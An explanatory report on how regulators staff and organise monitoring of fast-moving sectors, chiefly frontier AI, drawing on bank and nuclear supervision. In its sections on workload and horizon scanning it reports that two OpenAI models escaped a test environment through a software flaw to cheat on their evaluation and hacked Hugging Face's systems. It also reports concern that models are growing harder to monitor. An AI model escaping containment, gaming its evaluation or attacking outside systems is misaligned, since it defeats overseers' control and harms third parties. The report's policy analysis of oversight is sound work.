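# Staffing and methods for regulators that monitor fast-moving technology sectors

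## What does monitoring a fast-moving sector involve?

Regulators are public bodies that apply the law to a particular industry, such as aviation, medicines, banking or nuclear power. Much of their work takes place before anyone alleges that a company has broken a rule. Officials read the reports companies submit, follow new products, ask questions and note what has changed since they last looked. This continuing collection and reading of information is usually called monitoring. For staffing purposes, a sector is fast-moving when its products change faster than a regulator can finish an inspection, a test or a revision of its published advice.

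Frontier AI is an extreme example. The term means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. Toner and Fist, drawing on workshops that two American research centres held when laws on the subject were still proposals, pointed out that "frontier" can mean either the moving cutting edge or every model above some fixed level of risk. The choice affects how many officials a regulator needs, because models drop out of the first group once better ones overtake them, while the second group tends to grow every year. Toner and Fist thought the moving edge was the more feasible basis for regulation.

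The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "general-purpose AI (GPAI) model", for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. This includes many models that were never near the frontier. Providers of the most capable GPAI models, which the Act classes as models "with systemic risk", have extra duties.

### Five kinds of work

Officials who monitor a fast-moving sector do five kinds of work. A staffing estimate has to treat each kind separately because they need different people and follow different timetables.

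Monitoring a company means learning how it makes decisions, including who can stop a launch, as well as what its safety staff have reported and what has gone wrong recently. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that regulation itself should focus on companies, with statutes on frontier AI covering large developers instead of particular models or their uses.

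Following the technology means finding out what models in general can now do, which methods are spreading and what new dangers come with them, rather than watching any single company. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, does a good deal of this work. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years.

Testing a product is narrower than monitoring a sector. A tester runs one model under set conditions and records what happens, and the result holds for that version in that configuration.

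Keeping guidance current is mostly writing work. Guidance is a regulator's published account of how it reads or applies the law. A binding rule, made by a legislature or by a regulator it empowers, creates a duty, and breaking it can bring a penalty. Guidance normally has no such force by itself, so a company may depart from it if it can show that it meets the rule in another way. Broader rules leave more for guidance to explain. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, gives the example of a principle that developers should reduce risks "to an acceptable level". The regulator's staff have to explain to companies what level is acceptable, and revise that explanation when the models change. The paper also calls for an urgent build-up of regulatory capacity.

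Enforcement starts when officials suspect a breach. They gather evidence that will stand up in court, give the company a chance to reply and decide on a penalty. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that penalties under the AI Act's rules for frontier models can reach 3% of global turnover. Lawyers and investigators do more of the enforcement work than engineers, and legal procedure takes just as long when the industry is changing quickly.

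Supervision, which spans these categories, is monitoring by officials who can demand information from a company and choose what to examine and what to require. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills traces the model to banking, where supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at every level, evaluate new products before they reach the market and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. Their responses range from informal advice to delaying a launch. An office that only reads what companies choose to publish is monitoring without supervising, so it needs fewer people but learns less.

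### A model with a successor after 75 days

Officials who monitor a fast-moving sector may, for a time, have to monitor both a new model and its predecessor, because a new release does not by itself take the older model out of use. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). According to Horne (2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*), it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level on OpenAI's own scale of cybersecurity danger. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days later, on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Two other models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, came out in between (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

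To keep up with this one line of products, a regulator would have needed OpenAI's risk assessment, its reasons for the "Critical" rating and an account of its safeguards before 3 September, and then the same again in November. Quarterly reports would have been too slow, because a company could launch a model and its successor between two filings.

AISI tested models on Zero Energy, a "cyber range", or simulated company network, that a model tries to break into. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weak path for the model to find. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. That is about twice as long as GPT-6 Astra spent as OpenAI's leading model. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed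 every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." A test that the best models always pass cannot show which of them is more dangerous, so the institute now needs a harder one.

AISI tested the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November, before its release, and published the results on 1 December, when GPT-6 Astra had already had a successor for two weeks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show what the models are capable of, not what a member of the public could get from them. A model tested early may also change before release. After some early reviewers complained about GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, OpenAI suggested that the reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, according to Keverenge. Nothing indicates that such changes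 affected AISI's result, but a pre-release tester has to find out which version it had and whether the differences matter, which also takes staff time.

The trend is what matters to people following the technology. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 in model usage, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If an official had written in September that an attack of this kind takes most of two days and costs several hundred dollars, both figures would have been wrong by the end of November. AISI could not yet determine whether the improvement is limited to one company or extends across the industry, because it has not yet tested other developers' models on the range.

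Regulators would also have needed to revise their guidance. Any document that named a particular test as the measure of dangerous cyber ability, or described such attacks as beyond current models, would have been out of date before a normal public consultation could close. Numerical criteria can also become less useful as developers adapt to them. Many proposals rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Toner and Fist warned that this would give developers a reason to account for computation creatively. They compared it with the American rule that banks report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into small ones. They proposed letting the regulator update its criteria regularly, which is sensible but creates permanent work.

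If officials had suspected a breach in September, the investigators would still have been at an early stage when the successor arrived. They would have needed records of exactly which version ran and with which safeguards. By the time they could order a repair to GPT-6 Astra, it might have done little good. A finding about how the company decides to launch models would have stayed useful for longer, which is one practical argument for Ball and Ramakrishnan's emphasis on the developer.

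### Why speed makes the work harder

Stale information is the most visible difficulty in the Astra case, and more frequent reporting would only partly fix it. Officials also know far less about what is going on than the companies they regulate. In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, Howell (2024) calls this the agency problem and adds that even AI insiders are still learning what their systems can do. An honest company may therefore be unable to answer a regulator's question, and officials need enough skill of their own to judge whether "we don't know" is a reasonable reply.

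Speed widens the gap between what a company knows and what its regulator knows, because the company works with a model before outsiders see it. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that current safety practice clusters around product launches, whereas the most serious future risks are likely to arise earlier, when a developer uses its most advanced models internally for AI research. On this view, how often a regulator monitors a company should depend on how quickly safety can deteriorate inside it rather than on its release calendar. The essay concedes, however, that even a large supervisory team cannot read everything a company produces and has to rely on what the company selects and summarises, so more access does not close the gap.

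Specialists' skills also go out of date. Constantin reported that in the Zero Energy runs the models formed hypotheses, carried out experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Someone trained to judge a chatbot's answers to dangerous questions would not necessarily know how to read the record of a fifteen-hour break-in. Officials in older industries can be trained on agreed measures, such as Value at Risk in banking, which estimates likely losses, or the calculated frequency of reactor core damage in nuclear power. According to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, frontier AI has no comparable consensus on how to measure a model's safety. Every specialist therefore needs time each year for learning, and a staffing plan that assigns all their time to casework will underestimate how many specialists are needed.

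### Why headcounts are hard to compare

Staffing figures are usually given as either a number of people or a number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is the work of one person employed full time for a year, so two half-time staff make one FTE. The two figures differ when people divide their time. If six officials each spend a third of the year on frontier AI, the regulator can truthfully report a team of six, but it has two FTEs on the subject.

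A bigger source of confusion is which tasks the number covers. The AI Office employs more than 140 people, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to a Commission reply reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The larger figure overstates the monitoring staff because it includes units that, according to EUbusiness, fund research and encourage businesses to adopt AI. The smaller one leaves out a separate regulation and compliance unit, which contributes to investigations and penalties, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), published shortly before the office opened. Neither figure shows how many people work on enforcement.

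Planned posts also get confused with filled ones. The Law Society's May 2024 headline was a forecast. A year after the launch, data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* put the team at "more than 100 experts", which may or may not include administrative assistants. Comparing two regulators requires knowing whether each figure counts filled posts, whether it includes contractors and support staff, and above all which of the five kinds of work those people do.

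### Three questions about staff numbers

Records show how many staff a regulator has, once it is clear how they are counted. Calculating how many its workload requires takes a list of the work and an estimate of the hours for each item. Deciding how many would reduce risk enough to justify their cost requires a judgement about harm and value for money. People often confuse these questions in public argument. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, for instance, compared well over 100 responsibilities with a staff of a little over 125. The office may well be overloaded, but the comparison cannot show how many people are missing, because a responsibility can take a week a year or occupy a team of ten.

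The workload estimate also depends on what the law requires the regulator to do, which may not match where the danger lies. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, as Stan reported. The incident fell into a legal grey area for European enforcement because the AI Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, according to New York Times reporting that Uuk (2026) summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. A workload calculation based strictly on the Act's duties could allot almost no hours to this kind of event, so a regulator that looked fully staffed would have hardly anyone monitoring it. A statute can also require officials to process filings that do little to make anyone safer.

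Whether the cost is justified is the hardest question, and much of the case for large teams depends on the answer. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* accepts that assigning officials permanently to single companies is very expensive. It considers the expense justifiable only where accidents would be extremely damaging, and manageable only where there are few companies. Frontier AI meets the second condition for now, with three to six American companies by the essay's count. On the first condition, the essay assumes that the risks are at least as large as those in finance and nuclear power. A reader who doubts that assumption could accept all its points about speed and complexity and still prefer a small office.

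Supervision has drawbacks beyond the cost of salaries. Wills warns that supervisors may grow too deferential to the industry, use their discretion arbitrarily, hold back useful products or become a target for hackers who want company secrets. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind that essay, therefore argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, supervision could achieve it, and the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion. Wills concludes that frontier AI meets these conditions, which justifies having supervisors but doesn't establish how many a given company needs.

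## How do regulators organise teams to watch individual companies?

The number of officials needed to monitor a company depends partly on how the regulator organises their work. Under periodic inspection, a team examines a company as it stands on a given date, writes a report and moves on to the next one. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes this as the traditional way of supervising banks. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, still used it for smaller banks when the paper was written. One team can inspect many companies in a year, but the regulator learns little between visits.

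A dedicated team is a group of officials assigned to one company for a sustained period. They read its internal reports as they come out and get to know its managers. This takes many people. In 2014, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had between 8 and 21 full-time-equivalent staff on each of its teams for the largest companies, not counting the risk specialists who worked alongside them.

Resident inspectors have an office at the company's site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors, keeps at least two at every operating plant. In a horizontal review, officials examine one issue across several companies at once. These officials usually come from existing teams, so the review takes hours from their other work instead of requiring new posts. Large regulators tend to combine several of these arrangements.

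### A dedicated bank team's year

Eisenbach and colleagues all worked at the New York Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks. They interviewed its supervisors, read internal guidelines and analysed the hours staff recorded. They aimed to describe the work and did not assess whether it was efficient or effective. In February 2016 the New York Fed supervised 12 of the 16 companies that the Federal Reserve considered the largest and most complex. Nine were banking groups and three were other financial companies, such as the insurer MetLife.

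Each company had a team under a senior supervisory officer, who dealt with the chief executive and the board, while a deputy ran the team day to day. Financial analysts followed the company's earnings, its capital (the funds that absorb losses) and its liquidity (its ability to raise cash when customers want their money). Business line specialists learned how each major part of the company made its profits. Corporate function specialists covered governance, pay incentives and plans for winding the company up if it failed. Specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or computer failures, joined from separate departments and answered to both the head of the team and the head of their own department.

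At the start of the year, the team identified the main risks at the company, and the senior officer drafted a plan of what to monitor and examine over the next 12 months. A committee drawn from across the Federal Reserve set the final priorities and went over them with the team twice a year. The company did not see the plan. The team often had more work than its staff could do, so a good plan left some hours free for unexpected work.

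Most of the work after that was what the Federal Reserve calls continuous monitoring. Companies sent daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the team could ask for any other document the company produced. Because nobody could read all of it closely, staff looked mainly for changes. They also met managers regularly, sometimes without an agenda, and asked questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often asked several people the same question, since inconsistent answers can point to a problem.

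If something looked wrong, the team could hold extra meetings, request special data and test a sample of transactions, or it could open a formal examination. A formal examination required an introductory letter, a memo defining the scope, memos recording the findings, a closing meeting and a final report, and managers reviewed every stage. Teams often preferred the informal route because it was quicker to start. They also contributed to large horizontal programmes, including an annual review of capital that covered 33 companies in 2016.

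At the end of the cycle, the team proposed ratings from 1 (strongest) to 5. Other officials then reviewed the ratings of all the largest companies together, to keep the standard consistent. A poor rating could restrict a company's mergers and new branches.

Each problem that supervisors found created follow-up work, because they had to check that the company's fix worked and would last before closing the matter. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed issued its largest companies about 1,340 "matters requiring attention", which are written demands to fix something within a reasonable time, and 160 that required immediate attention. That comes to more than 30 a year for each company. The less urgent matters that companies had resolved by the end of the period had stayed open for an average of 1.4 years.

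Eisenbach and colleagues classified the work of 189 full-time-equivalent staff by activity. Regular monitoring and miscellaneous tasks took up 113, horizontal programmes 30, examinations of single companies 25 and more intensive monitoring 21. They also estimate that about half of the teams' work involved several companies, so even a team dedicated to one company spends much of its time on industry-wide questions. Much of the work they counted as monitoring presumably also served comparisons between companies.

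### How large the teams were

Eisenbach and colleagues calculated team sizes from hours worked in 2014, which staff reported themselves.

| Staff on the largest New York companies, in FTEs | Total | Average | Median | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 137 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 21 |
| Risk specialists | 104 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 18 |

Michael Bennett gives a different figure in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. Citing Eisenbach and colleagues, he writes that in 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The page he cites gives the range of eight to 21 and the average of 12, and covers only companies supervised from New York, some of which were not banks. The Federal Reserve's top group includes eight American banks today, but it had 16 members in early 2016.

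Bennett's figure is still roughly the right size if risk specialists are counted, since they bring the New York total to 241 FTEs, or about 20 per company. Bennett's claim that staff work "exclusively" on one company is harder to defend, because only a little over 30% of the risk departments' staff spent at least two-thirds of their time on a single company. The better figures to quote are 12 FTEs for a core team and about 20 with specialists.

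Even the figure of 20 leaves out many of the people a team depends on. The New York Fed's supervision group had about 675 staff at the end of 2014, of whom little more than a third worked on the largest companies. Many of the others supervised smaller or foreign banks, but 138 worked in management, operations and policy, including about 40 in training programmes for new examiners and risk specialists. A new regulator would have to build some of these functions too.

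### Joint teams in Europe

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks through joint supervisory teams, which combine its staff with officials from national authorities, so the ECB's headcount understates the number of people involved. *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (ECB, 2025) describes the joint team as a bank's main point of contact, while separate groups carry out on-site inspections and work that spans several banks. Inspectors who do not deal with a bank every week give its regular supervisors a second opinion, but this arrangement requires more coordination.

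The ECB has been trying to make better use of these teams by changing their annual review of each bank's risks, which used to rely heavily on year-end data. According to the ECB's report on its supervisory activities in 2025, the teams now make more use of inspections and thematic reviews, and can spread parts of the annual review over several years. The ECB applied this multi-year approach to 75% of the annual review's elements in 2025 and issued its decisions six weeks earlier than in previous years. It also planned shorter, more targeted inspections for 2026. Its work across banks in 2025 included workshops with 13 of them on their use of AI to score borrowers and detect fraud.

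### Resident inspectors at American reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant site and also sends teams from its regional offices. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a commission staff paper, put the standard programme for a two-reactor site at 2,012 hours of inspection a year, compared with about 2,165 in 2000. The 2026 figure is slightly less than one person's paid year of 52 forty-hour weeks, but residents also observe the plant every day and respond when something happens.

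In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) announced changes that cut baseline inspection hours by an estimated 38%, which would leave roughly 1,250 hours at a typical two-reactor site if the cut fell evenly. The number of resident inspectors stayed the same. The staff had treated two per site as fixed, and proposed giving residents some of the regional teams' work to keep them fully busy. Bennett counts 54 nuclear plants in the United States, so the minimum is about 108 residents however many hours the inspection manual prescribes. Most of the reduction therefore has to come from elsewhere. The agency's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* describes smaller and less frequent regional inspections, some of them done remotely. In April the commission also approved a plan to inspect plant security with about half the previous resources.

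The agency based its case for the cuts on 25 years of records. The yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60%, and emergency shutdowns since 2020 have averaged roughly half their level in the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. Those improvements happened under the older, heavier inspection programme, so they cannot show how plants will perform with less inspection. A law and a presidential order had also directed the agency to reduce burdens on the industry. Before the agency adopted the plans, one of its employees told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find," and described some of the discoveries as significant for safety.

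### What a team missed, and what it saw, at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve (2023) published its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*. Michael Barr, the official in charge of supervision, wrote that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (quoted in Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*).

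Staffing was part of the problem, especially in the early years. From 2016 to 2022, the assets of the American banking industry grew by 37%, while the Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount fell by 3%. The Federal Reserve found that supervisors' hours at Silicon Valley Bank fell between 2017 and 2019, as the bank grew rapidly, and fell again during the pandemic. The bank's examiners generally came from a pool of staff used to examining smaller banks.

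The bank's assets passed $100 billion in February 2021, which moved it into a group that a dedicated team supervises more closely. Nobody had planned the change. In March, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco asked for 12 more staff, for a total of 20 full-time equivalents, and received approval in June. In December 2022, the team had 15 full-time employees. Supervisors had not tightened their scrutiny as the bank approached the threshold, partly because senior officials worried about imposing the stricter requirements too early. Staff called the result a "cliff effect".

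The new team found problems quickly. An examination in November 2021 produced six findings on how the bank managed liquidity, which the previous team had rated "Strong" that May. The new supervisors considered rating the bank's governance as deficient that autumn, but they and other officials decided they lacked enough support for a downgrade so soon after a satisfactory rating. They examined governance in 2022 and issued the lower rating in August. They then began to draft an informal enforcement agreement, which several offices and the California state regulator had to review. It was still a draft when the bank failed almost seven months later.

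On 1 December 2022 the team sent senior officials a memo identifying liquidity as the bank's greatest exposure in a recession. Clients had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and the bank faced losses if it had to sell securities to pay them. But the Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate the dangers of the bank's concentrated group of depositors or its investment strategy. In August 2022 they still rated the bank's sensitivity to market risk as satisfactory.

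Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed, which suggests that attention was spread thinly. Thirteen concerned information technology, data or cybersecurity, six liquidity, and only one the modelling of interest-rate risk. Some of the technology problems may have been serious, but they did not cause the failure. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance requiring supervisors of large banks to weigh forward-looking risks as well as financial indicators.

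Five more people probably would not have saved the bank, given how much the team of 15 had found by the end of 2022. More staff between 2017 and 2020 might have made a larger difference, because supervisors could have found the weaknesses while there was time to correct them. The later delays came mainly from decisions about evidence and procedure. Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure from policymakers to reduce burdens on banks and to gather more proof before acting. In 2021, staff dropped a planned agreement on information technology because they expected policymakers not to pursue it.

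### Regulatory capture and its remedies

Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the companies it oversees instead of the public. Bennett distinguishes a material form, in which officials go easy on a company that may later hire them at a much higher salary, from a cultural form, in which constant contact leads them to adopt the company's outlook. Dedicated teams are especially vulnerable to both because their members work closely with one company, have wide discretion, and handle confidential information that outsiders cannot use to check their decisions.

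Bennett quotes a list of remedies from Wills's longer article. Regulators can rotate supervisors at least every five years, move them out of the company's offices, and make them wait several years before working for a company they supervised. They can also do more horizontal reviews, divide responsibility between agencies, have outsiders review the supervisors' work, recruit people with different views, or appoint someone to argue against the team's conclusions.

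The New York Fed had adopted several of these by 2014. It applied the five-year limit to all members of its company teams, and the heads of teams for the largest companies stayed for only about 2.3 years on average. The share of hours that team members spent on the companies' premises fell to about 55%, from roughly 90% over the previous decade, as the bank moved them back to its own offices, partly to make them more independent. Eisenbach and colleagues did not measure whether any of this made supervisors tougher or more accurate.

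Silicon Valley Bank offers some evidence on rotating supervisors, though it is only one case and several changes happened together. A new team arrived in 2021 and soon found weaknesses in an area that its predecessors had rated highly. Fresh eyes may have helped, but the new team was also larger and applied stricter standards. Rotation also had a drawback, because the new supervisors hesitated to overturn a recent rating by their colleagues. Frequent rotation makes that situation more common and loses knowledge of the company.

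Outside review worked less well. Staff at the Federal Reserve's headquarters assessed the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks every year and rated it "Strong" for 2022, praising the dedicated team's ability. The same headquarters staff took part in decisions about individual banks, so they were partly reviewing their own work. A reviewer with no role in those decisions would be a fairer test of the remedy. Involving a second agency added another round of comments to an enforcement agreement that was already late. Overlapping responsibility may help prevent a company from winning over its regulators, but it can also make it harder for them to act.

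Horizontal reviews have the strongest argument in their favour, though not yet the strongest evidence. A supervisor who has seen how ten companies handle a problem is less likely to accept one company's claim that its approach is normal. Cooling-off periods most directly address the temptation of a future job, but neither the New York study nor the supervisory record at Silicon Valley Bank shows whether they work. The reluctance to act in San Francisco came at least partly from the regulator's own leadership, and rotating examiners would not have changed that. It was not obviously a result of capture by the bank.

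### Would dedicated teams suit frontier AI developers?

Wills proposes a law that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer agreed to supervision. Officials would start with regular reports on development and safety testing, and could then ask for more information or observe internal meetings. At first they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If serious risks emerged, they could go as far as withdrawing a licence. Wills sees this as a way for governments to learn about dangers that are still speculative without committing to rigid rules too soon.

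Bennett goes further and argues that each leading developer should have a dedicated supervisory team. Supervisors would start with the company's own process for managing risk, then investigate more deeply where needed, for example by trying to replicate a surprising test result. They might read models' written reasoning, examine output logs and test versions without safety training. Bennett does not think they would need permanent desks at the company, but says they should work on its premises when they need access to a model's internal parameters, so that there is no second copy thieves could steal.

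Such teams would suit Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-focused approach, but the fact that other industries have them does not prove that they are worth having. Bennett himself warns that banking and nuclear power may have them for political reasons, and suggests that nuclear power is somewhat over-regulated relative to the harm it causes. His case for such teams in frontier AI depends on the sector sharing the features that make close supervision useful.

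Bennett thinks the money at stake gives AI developers an incentive to game fixed rules, although he is unsure which features of an industry make gaming likely. Companies can prepare for a standard form more easily than for officials who can ask unexpected questions. But those officials would still see mostly what the company selected for them, so the power to question individual employees and inspect original records matters at least as much as the size of the team.

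Complexity is a stronger reason to keep the same officials on a company than to give them discretion. An official who has followed a developer for two years should understand its systems and decisions much better than a visitor. Bennett believes that the lack of agreed safety measures for frontier AI makes flexible supervision more valuable, but it also makes action harder to justify. Supervisors in San Francisco hesitated over a downgrade even though their field had detailed manuals and decades of precedent, so officials judging an AI developer's safety could spend even longer building a case that satisfies their superiors.

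Rapid change is also a reason for continuous monitoring, provided the regulator can act quickly on what it learns. A team that speaks to a developer every week can learn about a new model, or a new internal use of an old one, well before an annual inspection would reveal it. But if changing a rating then takes nine months, as it did in San Francisco, the developer may have replaced the model several times. A dedicated team for AI would need authority to impose a temporary measure quickly and complete the full assessment afterwards. That authority increases the risk of arbitrary decisions, as Wills acknowledges.

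Governments may use such discretion even without supervisors. According to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its model Fable 5 after release, and the White House later put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. Officials with detailed knowledge of the companies might have made better decisions, or at least explained them better. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes instead giving much of the work to an industry-funded body under government oversight, but concedes that capture would be a real concern there too.

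Bennett takes the stakes as given. The nuclear regulator could cite a 25-year record of accident precursors and shutdowns when it decided how much inspection to cut. No comparable record exists for catastrophic harm from AI, so the decision to pay for dedicated teams has to rest on a judgement about risks that have mostly not materialised.

The small number of leading developers makes teams affordable, but weakens some of the protections against capture. With only three companies to supervise, an official who moved every 2.3 years would have worked on all of them in about seven years, and those companies would be the obvious next employers. Horizontal reviews would have few companies to compare. The number of companies to supervise may grow as older capabilities become cheaper to reproduce, and Bennett suggests lighter supervision for those below the top tier. But a company can outgrow the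 lower tier faster than its regulator can recruit a team, as Silicon Valley Bank did, so regulators would need to start assembling one while the company was still below the threshold.

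## How do regulators keep track of the technology itself?

A regulator has to notice early where the technology is heading so that it can start assembling a team before a company crosses a threshold. Horizon scanning is the organised search for developments that may later need a regulator's attention. Company supervisors contribute to it, but an important change may appear first in a research paper, at an unsupervised start-up or in an accident abroad.

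### How horizon scanning works

Staff begin by collecting signals, which are pieces of news that might matter later. Signals include research results, incident reports, steep falls in the cost of a capability and questions that several companies ask in the same month. Staff then filter the signals by merging duplicates, setting aside marketing claims and dropping anything clearly unrelated to the regulator's task. They should not drop a signal merely because current law doesn't cover it, since one purpose of a scan is to find gaps in the law.

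Regulators also have to judge how relevant and urgent a signal is. A signal is relevant if, were it true, the regulator would have to change a test, a priority or guidance. Its urgency depends on how soon harm could occur and how long the regulator needs to respond. AISI's Zero Energy range took five months to build, so a sign that models might beat it within six months would already have been urgent for the people who had to build the next one.

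Each signal that passes initial screening needs a named official who must recommend a response by a set date. The official may recommend waiting and looking again in three months, questioning companies, ordering a test, starting to revise guidance or opening an investigation.

Staff periodically review the developments that surprised them to find out whether nobody collected the signal, somebody filtered it out, or an official received it and did nothing. A regulator can tell which of these happened if it keeps the signals it discards. Reading more widely will not help if officials ignore the warnings they already receive.

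### From an escaped model to a list of questions

The EU's response to the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by two OpenAI models shows part of this procedure. Stan described the hack as the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's live systems. The models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software to cheat on their own evaluation. OpenAI confirmed the incident, so the AI Office did not have to discover it independently.

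Deciding how to respond to the escape was harder. The AI Office could not demand documents from OpenAI until 2 August, when its enforcement powers began. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that it was still unclear whether the AI Act covered the escape. By then the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

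Five days before that report, the European Commission had convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts who advise on the AI Act. According to the Commission, the experts discussed the loss-of-control incidents and two broader developments: monitorability, or how well people can check what a model is doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

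After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked about every containment breach by a model, any effect on the EU, and the changes the companies had since made to their risk assessments and safety and security practices.

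About eleven weeks passed between OpenAI's confirmation and the special meeting. Some of that delay is understandable, because the Commission had appointed the panel only in June and the AI Office was just starting to use its powers. But Uuk noted that by early October the Commission was facing criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

A request for information is a small regulatory decision because it doesn't require companies to change their models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter in which three civil society groups urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The letter also argued that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check claims about computing power and test results. In the July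 case, the AI Office is likewise relying on the companies to report how often their own containment failed.

The questions about monitorability are a better example of scanning than the questions about the hack. According to a news report that Uuk summarised, the Commission also asked the companies about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This trend is gradual, so no single accident would have forced the Commission to notice it. The panel discussed it on 9 October, and by 24 November it was among the Commission's questions. The panel may well have suggested it, although the Commission does not attribute individual questions to anyone in its account.

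### Where to put the specialists

A regulator can place the people who make these judgements in a central technology unit, inside each policy or enforcement team, or on an outside panel. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has long experience with the first two. Its technologists describe that history in *Building Tech Capacity in Law Enforcement Agencies* (2024).

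In 1934, an FTC board that reviewed advertisements in periodicals took on radio, and its successor began monitoring television in 1948. The agency opened an Internet Lab in 1999 and a Mobile Tech Unit in 2010. Within a couple of years, the FTC had renamed the mobile unit and broadened its mission to technology in general. This history supports giving a scanning team a broad brief from the start, because a unit defined by one technology will need redefining when the next one arrives.

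Since February 2023 the FTC has had a central Office of Technology. Its specialists help investigators ask technical questions and analyse the answers, advise on policy and research, and highlight market trends and emerging technologies. Horizon scanning is mainly part of that last task, so the same people have to divide their time between it and live cases. According to the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, the FTC's 2025 budget request included plans to hire more software engineers, designers and researchers and to rely less on outside consultants. Because these were only plans, they don't show how many people the office has today.

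The FTC staff report does not recommend one structure for every agency. It suggests that a central unit makes it easier to share methods and move technologists to the teams that need them. Technologists who sit permanently with one group of lawyers work with them more consistently and can develop deeper knowledge of one subject. Agencies with several offices may prefer to put some technologists in each.

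A central horizon-scanning unit makes somebody responsible for developments that fit no existing team, but it later has trouble persuading busy policy teams to take responsibility for what it finds. Specialists inside a policy team have less persuading to do, but they are more likely to miss changes outside their own subject.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2019) also chose a central unit. It recruited 15 data scientists in six months for its Data, Technology and Analytics unit, which later grew to almost 50 people, including engineers and behavioural scientists. Menon (2026) reported in *Digital markets unit at UK’s CMA has shrunk* that the staff of the CMA's separate Digital Markets Unit shrank by 16% after the unit gained powers over the largest technology companies.

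Much of the CMA's current technology spending goes into detecting breaches. SCL's *CMA launches first phase of new Strategy 2026-9* describes spending on AI and data analytics to scan public procurement for bid-rigging, in which companies secretly agree who will win a contract. Wolters Kluwer's *CMA Charts a New Course for 2026/27* adds algorithmic collusion as a target, in which pricing software helps competitors keep prices high. These tools search for misconduct that is already happening, so they would not alert the CMA to a technology that has yet to reach the market.

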